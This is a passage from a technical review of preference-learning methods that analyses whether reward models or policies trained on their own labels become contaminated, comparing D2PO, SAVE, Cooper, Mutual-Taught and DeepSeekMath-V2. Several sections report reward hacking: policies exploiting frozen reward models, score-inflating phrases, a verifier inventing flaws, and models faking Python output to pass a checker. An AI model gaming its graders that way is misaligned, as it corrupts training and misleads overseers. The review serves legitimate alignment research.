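Mixing older trusted pairs into each batch did not help either, with a best result of 14.5. D2PO trained the policy on 64,000 silver-labelled pairs without this breakdown, which suggests that the variety of its pairs mattered. The bottom row also bears on the contamination hypothesis, because the policy collapsed even though every label in that run came from the trusted formula.

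The evidence from chat is weaker. With 500 labels from GPT-4, D2PO raised the trusted reward further than the alternatives did. Singhal and colleagues also tested the chat models on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for answer length:

| Chat model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.34% |
| Frozen reward model | 8.10% |
| GPT-4 labels only | 6.37% |
| D2PO with GPT-4 labels | 8.26% |
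| Eurus labels only | 10.43% |
| D2PO with Eurus labels | 6.34% |

The paper describes these results as showing no loss of performance, but two of the five trained models finished below the starting model. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the two GPT-4 results are hard to tell apart. The four-point gap between the two Eurus results is harder to attribute to chance, and it favours the policy without a discriminator. Singhal and colleagues point out that their trusted rewards do not necessarily match what AlpacaEval measures, so D2PO may have scored higher on Eurus's reward and lower on AlpacaEval. The researchers also chose the D2PO checkpoints by the discriminator's reward and the others by the highest trusted reward, which complicates the comparison.

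### When the policy judged itself

The contamination hypothesis comes from a comparison of three discriminators, each with the same number of trusted labels. The first was the usual reward model. The second was a separate copy of the language model, which trained with DPO on trusted labels alone and scored answers by its implicit reward. The third was the policy itself, which scored its own answers by its implicit reward while training on both the trusted labels and the silver labels it had just made.

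The two separate discriminators did about equally well overall. The self-judging policy did best of all on Contrastive Distillation, but it failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector.

The separate discriminators performed almost equally, and the DPO discriminator calculates its scores with the same formula as the self-judging policy, so the formula cannot be what made self-judging fail. Singhal and colleagues suggest that feeding noisy labels back into the policy corrupts its ability to discriminate.

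The result contradicts Yuan and colleagues' experiments less directly than it may seem to. Their case for a single model relied on its grading skill improving with the rest of its training. The models in the synthetic tasks had at most 1.3 billion parameters and judged only through probabilities, so they had no such skill to improve.

### Why Contrastive Distillation went the other way

The trusted reward in Contrastive Distillation has almost the same form as an implicit reward:

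trusted reward = log p_1.3b(y|x) − log p_125m(y|x)

implicit reward = β·[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

If the reference is OPT-125m and the policy learns to imitate OPT-1.3b perfectly, the implicit reward equals β times the trusted reward, so the policy ranks every pair correctly. Learning to write like the larger model is the same task here as learning to judge, so updates that improve the writing should also improve the judging. On Word Collector, by contrast, the policy has to express a count of listed words through changes in the probability of whole answers. Singhal and colleagues note the resemblance between the implicit and trusted rewards when they describe the OPT task, but they do not test whether it explains the result.

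Their appendix gives a reason to doubt that the convenient form of the reward is enough for a discriminator to do well. A separate DPO discriminator has the same form, but it ranked only 44% of pairs correctly on early answers from this task, and 50 extra labels did not change that.

The task may also reward repetition. Of the six sample answers in the paper, the two with the highest rewards are rows of dots. A larger model is probably more certain than a smaller one that a row of dots will continue. If training on its own verdicts makes a policy repetitive, that would lower its reward on Unique Nouns but could raise it here. This is a guess from a few examples, and checking it would require reading the self-judging policy's answers.

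Contrastive Distillation had only one trusted label for every 32 silver labels, half the rate of the other three tasks, so a better supply of trusted labels does not explain the result. The researchers report that training failed with a smaller share of trusted labels.

### Two changes at once

The self-judging condition differs from D2PO in two ways. The policy and the discriminator share weights, and the discriminator trains on silver labels. A clean test would change one at a time:

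| | Discriminator trains on trusted labels only | Discriminator also trains on silver labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate weights** | D2PO, with a reward model or a DPO discriminator | Not run |
| **Shared weights** | Possible only if the policy uses no silver labels | Self-judging policy |

Without the run in the upper right, the experiment cannot show that contamination caused the failures. At least three explanations fit the results.

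When one model serves as both policy and discriminator, its scores can be corrupted by contaminated labels and by interference between the two roles. Each DPO step that changes how the model writes also changes how it scores, so its scores could become less reliable even if every label were right. A separate discriminator would avoid this interference whatever labels it trained on.

The self-made labels may also contain too little new information. They always agree with the policy's current ranking, so only the trusted labels can correct it. On Word Collector, the self-judging policy made 64,000 updates with 4,000 trusted labels. That is the same ratio as in the run that reused each trusted label 16 times, which collapsed even though all its labels were correct.

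One comparison shows that the self-made labels did harm. On Unique Nouns, a policy trained only on the trusted labels learned the task, but the self-judging policy, which had the same trusted labels plus 16,000 of its own, failed to converge. This shows harm to the policy's writing, but not necessarily to its judgment. Bad labels can make a policy write worse whether or not they damage its judgment, and in this condition the same weights are used for both writing and judging.

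A smaller difference is that the separate discriminators trained at twice the policy's learning rate, so each trusted label could change them more.

The comparison lacks a run in which the separate reward model is trained on its own silver labels as well as the trusted ones. If that model failed on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, the labels would be the likely cause. If it stayed accurate, the shared weights would be a more likely cause. A second run, with every label corrected by the formula, would separate the effect of wrong labels from that of extra training. Neither run would take much time or money, since the formula labels pairs for free and a D2PO run with OPT-125m took about two and a half hours. Lang, Huang and Li do train a separate discriminator on silver labels, but their method was not part of this comparison.

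### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

D2PO also needs its starting assumption to hold, because a discriminator that learns slowly would give the policy thousands of bad labels between trusted batches. Singhal and colleagues tested how fast their discriminators adapt. They took answers from the first sixteenth of a training run, trained each discriminator on 5 or 50 new trusted pairs, and measured its accuracy on 250 others from the same period:

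| Discriminator | New trusted pairs | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Unique Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| DPO | 5 | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| DPO | 50 | 56.5% | 44% | 54% |
| Reward model | 0 | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| Reward model | 5 | 61% | 57% | 56.5% |
| Reward model | 50 | 62% | 57% | 56% |

The reward models also improved on answers from the next sixteenth of training, while the DPO discriminators again showed no change. The researchers call this initial evidence that reward models adapt faster, and suggest that the reward-model objective is more purely about telling answers apart.

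The results support a modest version of that claim. With 250 test pairs, the standard error is about three points, so the gain on Word Collector may be noise. The jump from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation is much larger, but it came from five examples, and another 45 brought no further improvement. Five examples are hardly enough to teach a task, but they could reverse a crude preference, such as one for longer answers, and a complete reversal would turn 43% into exactly 57%. Faster adaptation also made little difference in the full experiments, where the two kinds of discriminator performed about equally well by the end.

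Other researchers have found larger differences between implicit and explicit reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a test in which Gemma-2B models learned from one set of answers and then ranked answers by newer models, including one that had been through repeated rounds of DPO. The implicit reward was consistently less accurate than an explicit reward model. The answers that D2PO's discriminators judge change in a similar way, but the discriminators receive new labels during training, so they don't have to generalise as far.

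It is a theoretical puzzle why any separate discriminator should help. A reward model learns about the trusted source only from the trusted labels, so passing those labels through it can lose information but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. If reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, then under ideal conditions, training a reward model first leads to the same best policy as training the policy directly on the preferences.

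In practice, training through a reward model usually works better. Swamy and colleagues investigated why on a summarisation task with Pythia models, using DPO to optimise the policy in every case so that the choice of optimiser could not explain the difference. They found problems with several hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is that, for many tasks, a simple rule is enough to check an answer, even though writing a good one is complicated. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and the policy then has to search only among behaviours that satisfy some simple rule. In the library, for example, "a reservation blocks renewal" is easy to learn from a few pairs and is enough to judge thousands of others.

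This supports having a discriminator, but it does not show that the policy itself would be a bad one. One might think that a policy is a worse judge because it must also learn to write the answers it prefers. Razin and colleagues cite D2PO as a source of that idea and prove that it is wrong. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than this factor:

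e^(δ/β)

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, a policy that judges perfectly may still write one only about seven times in a million. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, and the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows that training can produce one.

The two findings are compatible. Judging can be easier to learn than writing, as D2PO assumes, even if having to write isn't what makes a policy a poor judge. The argument for separate weights then has to rest on other grounds, such as contamination or the implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording.

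### Later systems with the same rule

The largest test of a similar design comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a reward model, both starting from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In each round, the policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated person chooses between two of the sixteen. The reward model trains only on these 64 choices. It then ranks other pairs for the policy to learn from, including answers to 64 further prompts for which there are no choices.

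Unlike D2PO, this method takes account of the reward model's confidence. Leaving out a penalty that limits sudden changes, the policy's update for an answer y compared with y′ is:

[ P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε ] · ∇ log π(y|x)

P is the reward model's estimate, and ε is a small positive constant. For a pair with a P of 0.82, the first two terms give a weight of 0.32. For a pair with a P of 0.52, they give 0.02, so an estimate close to chance has little effect. D2PO would train on both pairs with the same kind of label.

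Asghari and colleagues also tried several methods that train the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. The best of them improved somewhat on ordinary RLHF but did much less well than the version with a reward model. This is good evidence for keeping a discriminator, but it doesn't show whether self-generated feedback would contaminate one, because no policy in the comparison trained on its own verdicts. The main result, matching ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, also depends on a method for choosing which pairs to label. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the person giving feedback and graded the final answers, so the result measures how well the policy scores with that model.

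Without the constant ε, performance rose for a while and then dropped sharply, even though the reward model was trained only on trusted choices. Together with the Word Collector run that reused its labels, this result shows that a late collapse is not enough to diagnose contamination.

Two other systems apply parts of the rule in different settings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that writes critiques and a separate model that scores them. At every step, the scoring model trains on new critiques for the data that has human feedback before it scores the rest. D2PO labels each batch before it updates the discriminator, so its silver labels always come from a slightly older version of the discriminator.

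*EvoHIL* (2026) trains robots while a person watches, using a classifier that judges from camera images whether the robot has finished its task. The classifier's output can trigger a reward, but only the person's confirmation can create a positive training example. This protects only the positive examples. The negative ones come from moments that nobody confirmed, so a success that the person missed could enter the data as a failure. A new version of the classifier must also pass a test on held-out data before it replaces the old one.

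An independent rerun of D2PO does little to settle its value. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) compares D2PO's discriminator with PairRM, a small, publicly available reward model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 22.03% with D2PO and 22.19% with PairRM. The paper treats the near-tie as a success for D2PO, because its discriminator had no ready-made reward model to rely on. But the Llama model scored 22.92% before training with either method, so neither improved its win rate. The rerun also didn't test a model that judges its own responses.

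The strongest evidence against a general ban on self-made labels comes from chat models. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, a policy labels its own answers by its implicit reward, as in D2PO's failed condition, and trains on them. The method adjusts the scores to discourage long answers and mixes in human preference data from the original DPO training. Length-controlled win rates rose by 8.02% for a model based on Zephyr and by 9.35% for another. D2PO's self-judging policy also trained on trusted labels throughout, so the presence of such labels cannot fully explain why the results differed. The chat models were far larger and had already learned from many human preferences, which probably made their first self-made labels much more accurate.

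## The case for training the discriminator on labels made without new human judgments

A discriminator that learns only from trusted labels has to wait for them while the policy keeps changing. Supporters of a third position think D2PO gives up too much by banning machine-made labels. They argue that a discriminator has to change as fast as the policy does, that nobody can afford human labels at that pace, and that machine-made labels are good enough if they are filtered or checked.

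*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) both start from the problem that a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also objects to using labels from a stronger model, because that model's ability then limits the discriminator's.

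A reward model's own grades contain no new information about what people want. Some methods therefore try to get information from the models in other ways, such as from the reward model's confidence or from which version of the policy wrote an answer. Others use an outside check, such as an answer key.

### Labels from the reward model's own confidence

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of the labels in a preference dataset and had it label the rest. Each question in the dataset comes with two answers, and the model estimates the probability that each answer is good. It then repeats this loop:

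1. The model scores both answers to every unlabelled question.
2. It keeps the pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
3. If too few pairs qualify, it instead keeps pairs whose two probabilities differ by at least 0.3. On one dataset, "enough" meant about 600.
4. If too few pairs pass that test either, training stops. Otherwise the model trains on the pairs it kept, along with those from earlier loops.

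Training a reward model on its own labels can help even without new human judgments. Suppose the library's reward model has learned from the librarian that answers stating a clear rule are good. Among the pairs it is confident about, the better answers also tend to give a due date. Retraining on those pairs teaches it to reward due dates, which helps when neither answer states a rule. But if the answers that state clear rules also happen to end with friendly paragraphs, retraining teaches it to reward friendliness too.

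In the experiments it mostly helped. These are the accuracies for reward models built on Llama 3 8B, measured on held-out pairs with the datasets' original labels:

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | After self-labelling | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chat) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

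Across three base models and four datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 7.88 points and finished 0.3 points below that of models trained on every label. So a discriminator can train on its own labels for several rounds and improve by an external standard, which counts against the claim that self-generated labels always corrupt the discriminator.

It is harder to say how much the self-made labels contributed. On Stack Overflow, the Llama 3 model did as well with 15% of the labels as with all of them, so a lack of labels was not limiting its performance there. On HH-RLHF, it started only 7 points above chance and may just have needed more training. Training it for longer on the same 15% would separate the effect of the self-made labels from that of additional training.

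The confidence filter is also loose, since it passes a pair scored 0.56 and 0.44. The first loop added 4.54 points on average. The second added the least and lowered accuracy in at least one case, and the researchers attribute the later recovery to the 0.3 rule, which brought in different pairs. Their convergence proof assumes that confident labels are right more than half the time in every loop. Labels that are right 55% of the time satisfy this assumption but could still worsen a model that is already 70% accurate.

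The larger limitation is that the loop did not include a policy. All the answers came from existing datasets, and Huang and colleagues trained policies only after the reward model was finished. They suggest letting the improved policy write new answers for the reward model to label, but they did not try it because PPO requires too much compute. The policy therefore could not exploit the reward model, or make it outdated by producing new kinds of answers, while the reward model was still training.

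### Labels from the policy's progress

Shi and colleagues put the policy inside the loop and take their labels from its history. If training has just improved the policy, its new answer to a prompt should usually be better than its old one. Their experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an existing reward model of the same size:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
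2. DPO trains the policy. The preferred answer is the shortest one with an above-average score, and the rejected answer is the one with the lowest score.
3. The reward model compares each saved version of the new policy with the old policy on 2,000 prompts. The version with the most wins goes forward, and training stops if its win rate is below 60%.
4. The old and new policies both answer a separate set of prompts. The new policy's answer gets the label "better".
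5. A filter removes pairs in which the reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one. "Much" means by more than one standard deviation of the old answers' scores.
6. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs from the first policy update.

Two details protect the reward model. It restarts from its original weights in every round, so a wrong label from an early round can affect it later only through the answers of a policy that learned from that label. The filter also keeps mild disagreements, in which the reward model slightly prefers the old answer but the label favours the new one, because only those pairs can correct the reward model's ranking. Stricter filters that removed these pairs, or relabelled them to match the scores, changed benchmark results by less than a point in either direction.

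Neither detail deals with exploitation. If the library's policy has learned to open its answers with "According to library policy", only the new answers have that opening, so the method labels the opening as an improvement. The filter lets these pairs through because the reward model scores them highly.

The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 nevertheless rose from 23.1% to 54.1% in two rounds, while three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%. A different policy, Mistral-7B, reached 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original, so the reward model's improvement was not specific to the policy that had supplied its data.

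Shi and colleagues also tested the reward models on new answers from the trained policy. For each of 2,000 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4 compared the picks in place of human readers. GPT-4 preferred the updated model's pick on 67.3% of prompts and the original's on 12.2%.

A fixed benchmark can miss changes in a reward model that affect the policy trained with it. On RewardBench, the reward model's average rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, with the whole gain coming from the reasoning category because small changes in the other three cancelled out. When the researchers trained the reward model only on pairs that the original reward model had labelled, its RewardBench score did not fall noticeably, but the policy trained with it lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval.

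A longer run shows where the method's central assumption fails. The researchers divided the policy's prompts into four parts and updated the policy four times:

| Policy update | Win rate over the previous policy, according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

After the fourth update, the reward model still preferred the new policy on most prompts, although GPT-4 rated that policy clearly worse than the previous one. If training had continued, the worse answers would have received the label "better". The 60% rule stops training in time here, but the researchers chose the threshold knowing the first round's figure was 63.5%, and they tested it only on this decline.

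Their theoretical analysis does not cover this case. Its proof of steady improvement assumes that the labels are unbiased, and a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model breaks that assumption.

### A separate threshold for each prompt

Wang and colleagues' method, SAVE, updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning and is meant to avoid creating false preferences between equally good answers. In one of their examples, the policy is asked to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. It answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both right, and the reward model scores them 7.469 and 7.719. A method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest could train the reward model to widen this gap, which would teach it only to prefer one wording over the other.

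SAVE gives the reward model a second output, the value V(x), which predicts the average reward of the current policy's answers to prompt x. The method then grades each answer against that prediction:

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

In the film example V is 5.375, so the two answers have advantages of 2.09 and 2.34 and both count as good. At each step the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. SAVE divides them into a good set G, with advantages of zero or more, and a bad set B. It skips the prompt if either set is empty, and otherwise trains the reward model on this loss:

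loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ_{y in G} log[ e^r(y) / (e^V + Σ_{y′ in G} e^r(y′)) ] − log[ e^V / (e^V + Σ_{y in B} e^r(y)) ]

The first term raises the scores of good answers relative to V, and the second lowers the scores of bad ones. V then moves towards the average score of all 16 answers, and the policy trains on the updated rewards.

A filter removes answers whose scores are too close to V. It keeps an answer only if σ(|a|) is at least μ, where a is the answer's score minus V. The threshold μ starts at 0.75, so at first an answer must score at least 1.1 points above or below V. But μ falls during training and reaches 0.5 halfway through the 320 steps. Since σ(|a|) is never less than 0.5, the filter removes nothing from then on, and an answer that scores barely above V counts as good. As a second safeguard, the main part of the reward model learns at one-twentieth of the policy's rate for the whole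 run.

SAVE's labels always follow the reward model's current scores. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy supplies useful training examples because, under certain assumptions, maximising reward leads it towards answers the reward model misjudges. That explains why the answers are informative, but their labels come from the same mistaken scores.

The table gives average accuracy on six public tests of reward models, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy:

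| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before updating | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest | 76.1% |
| Each group's mean score as the threshold | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a policy that does not change | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The gain over further training on old data is 0.9 points, and only 0.3 points with a smaller Qwen2.5 policy. The advantage of letting the policy change is also uncertain. About two-thirds of it comes from one test, JudgeBench, on which SAVE's score varied by about three points when only the reinforcement-learning algorithm changed.

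The largest effect in the table came from replacing the learned threshold, V, with the mean score of each group of 16 answers, which lowered the reward model's accuracy by more than seven points. The size of the drop is surprising, because V is itself trained to predict that mean. One likely reason is that a group's own mean always splits the group, even when all 16 answers are correct, while a learned prediction can lie below all of them. The reward model had its own weights and still lost accuracy by training on labels derived from its own scores, an arrangement Singhal and colleagues did not test. The result falls short of the missing experiment, because this version had no trusted labels to counter the self-made ones, but it shows that separate weights do not prevent this kind of damage.

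The improved reward model gave the best results when it was finished before policy training began. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward model brought the Qwen3 policy to a length-controlled win rate of 51.68% on AlpacaEval 2. A policy trained alongside SAVE reached 53.28%, and a fresh policy trained with the finished reward model reached 54.24%. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which adapts the reward model by feeding it the policy's internal activations instead of retraining all of it, reached 52.00% in the same comparison.

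For agents that use software tools, *Reward Engine* (2026) tests an evaluator against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the evaluator still handles the earlier cases. It then freezes the evaluator during use.

### Labels from an answer key

Mathematics exercises come with answer keys, so a program can supply labels that do not depend on the reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the key. Math-Verify is strict about format. On a test set with 549 correct solutions, it accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, giving a precision of 96% and a recall of 63%.

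This makes the program a harsh judge, because it marks more than a third of correct work as wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters grade the policy, and use the program to train the reward model. The reward model sees the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution. Each step of training works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores.
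2. The program picks out one solution that it accepts as correct.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if the program still accepts the result.
4. The reward model trains on the two versions with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The labels on the correct solutions are reliable because the program is rarely wrong when it accepts a solution. Its rejections are weaker evidence, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected on the same test set were correct. The reliability of a "wrong" label therefore depends mainly on the assistant following its instructions, and the assistant was another copy of the small model that the policy started from.

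| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.93% | 54.63% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48% | 57.55% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 29.70% | 24.80% |
| Updated reward model | 58.02% | 58.05% | 42.69% |

With the frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from 58% to below 52% near step 120 while the average reward rose almost to 1.0, a clear sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

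The updates may have worked because of how the method builds its pairs. If the policy finds a phrase that wrongly raises the reward model's score, the phrase will also appear in some of its correct solutions. The assistant's rewrite will often keep the phrase and change the result. The phrase then appears on both sides of a pair, so the reward model learns to ignore it. This would explain why made-up mistakes protected the reward model against the policy's real ones, but Hong and colleagues did not test it.

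Updating the reward model works far better than freezing it, but only slightly better than using Math-Verify alone, with average gains of 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. The Qwen gain shrank to 0.38 when the researchers rounded the reward model's scores to 0 or 1, like Math-Verify's scores. The method needs a rule to label its data, and where such a rule exists, using it directly as the reward works almost as well.

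Hong and colleagues also report that the updated reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of solutions, stayed around 89.7% throughout training, so the updates did not damage its judgment of familiar solutions. This is weak evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward model. The frozen model's accuracy on the same set could not change either, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Grading a sample of the policy's newest solutions every few steps would have been a better check and taken little compute. Every training problem has a reference answer, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model given that answer judges 94% of VerifyBench correctly, so it could have done the grading.

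Outside labels can also come from existing data. *CoRe* (2026) trains a reward model for video generation on real videos with known preferences, and updates it five to ten times for each update of the generator. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training when the reward model was fixed, but stayed near zero when it was trained alongside the generator. The paper cautions that matching scores do not guarantee matching quality.

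### Labels from repeated checking

A written proof has no short final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek labelled proofs for a model that both writes and checks them. The verifier, which does the checking, lists a proof's problems and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).

Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier was trained with a reward that increased as its scores got closer to theirs. But it could still get this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, was trained on those ratings to judge whether the reported problems were real. Multiplying the reward for accurate scores by the reward from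 the meta-verifier removed most of the incentive to invent flaws. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though these scores came from the meta-verifier itself.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m further checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
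3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure relies on two ideas. Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and many attempts find more than a single attempt. If each independent analysis has a probability q of catching a real flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is:

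P(all n miss) = (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.2 and n = 16, the chance that every analysis misses the flaw is about 3%, so a verifier that usually misses it in a single analysis can still produce a good label and learn from it. The label adds new information, and producing it takes computing time instead of expert time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, q is zero, and no number of analyses will help. The faulty proof gets full marks, and the verifier then trains on that label. Any contamination should therefore build up in the errors that the verifier is least able to detect.

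In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. The final model's results offer some indirect evidence. On the hardest contest problems, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of the model's own checks. If the verifier were easy to fool, this search would turn up flawed proofs that passed. Mathematicians who graded the best proofs found five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real gaps in its own proofs. These contest problems are a small sample, and they test the finished system, not the effect of its automatic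 labels.

Tasks such as creative writing have neither an answer key nor errors that a second reader can confirm. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an attempt to use labels from other tasks instead. The model first learns from preference data to compare pairs of its own answers against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, it also attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and coding, and training uses those results to keep updating its judgment. According to Kimi's launch post, the aim is to keep the model accurate at judging answers from its latest version.

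These labels are reliable and recent, but they concern different tasks from the ones where the critic's verdict matters. A library assistant that gets better at checking whether a fine adds up has not necessarily become a better judge of tact. The approach relies on transfer between skills, as does Yuan and colleagues' case for a single model. The report credits the approach with improvements in areas such as creative writing, but its account of the critic gives no accuracy figure for such tasks.

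### How far these results test contamination

A convincing test would run for a long time and compare the discriminator's verdicts on the policy's newest answers with trusted labels. The published measurements each cover part of this:

| Method | Length of the main run | Answers used to test the discriminator | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling by confidence (Huang and colleagues) | 3 loops | Held-out dataset answers | Original dataset labels |
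| Newer answer labelled better (Shi and colleagues) | 2 rounds | New policy answers, and a fixed benchmark | GPT-4, and benchmark labels |
| SAVE (Wang and colleagues) | 320 steps | Six fixed benchmarks | Benchmark labels |
| Rule and assistant (Hong and colleagues) | About 195 steps | One fixed benchmark | Benchmark labels |
| Repeated checking (Shao and colleagues) | At least 2 rounds with automatic labels only | New proofs | Experts, with no figure given |

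The short runs matter because damage can appear late. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the policy with the frozen reward model looked stable for more than 100 steps before it collapsed, and Shi and colleagues' policy improved for three updates before it got worse. A method that looks stable after two or three rounds may still fail with more training.

Tests on fixed benchmarks can reveal broad contamination, as they did when SAVE used group means, but they cannot reveal a loss of accuracy on the policy's latest answers. Shi and colleagues and Shao and colleagues come closest to measuring that loss with their tests on new answers. Neither group reports how often the discriminator agreed with people on those answers, or how that agreement changed from one update to the next.

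## Do wrong self-made labels fade or grow during training?

Any judge that trains on its own labels trains on some wrong ones. The judge recovers without help if the right labels cancel out the wrong ones, but its errors can grow, even from a low starting rate, if each wrong label makes the next one more likely.

### Random mistakes and consistent mistakes

Suppose the librarian is tired and marks the wrong answer on 20% of pairs, at random. *ROPO* (2024) works out what DPO learns from such labels. Let P be the probability that a careful label favours answer A, and let ε be the probability that a label flips. If ε is below one half, the best-fitting policy favours A with this probability:

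P′ = P + (1 − 2P)·ε

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

P′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)·(P − 1/2)

With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, P′ is 0.74. Random flips shrink the preference, but they do not reverse it.

A weaker preference still makes the trained policy worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO policies trained with some labels randomly flipped against one trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes tolerates more errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared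 with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance depends heavily on the model.

A policy that labels its own answers repeats its mistakes instead. Suppose it ranks 80% of pairs correctly. Its overall error rate is 20%, the same as the tired librarian's, but its errors always fall on the same fifth of the pairs. The self-made labels for those pairs have an error rate of 100%, far above the limit of one half.

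Many of the usual defences also fail against this pattern. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses the model's own margins to find suspicious labels and gives them less weight. Even with random flips, at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. It can't flag self-made labels, because they match the policy's own margins. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair and reverses the direction of training when that rate exceeds one half. But if the model is confident in the suspect label, the loss gives the pair almost no weight, so the reversal does little to correct the policy.

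Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced answer keys with wrong answers from the model itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even with the true error rate supplied. These wrong labels stayed fixed during training, whereas labels that a model makes as it trains change with the policy.

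The error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to what follows. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the checker that gave the rewards. Random errors mostly slowed the training. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python code and invent its output. By Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an intact checker. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm because the models could add the word and still do the sum, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

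Egashira and colleagues also tried one checker that accepted near misses on either side of the true answer and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models steadily in one direction.

### The feedback loop for a single pair

The DPO loss is simple enough to show how a self-made error develops when nothing else interferes. The derivation below illustrates this but leaves out much of real training.

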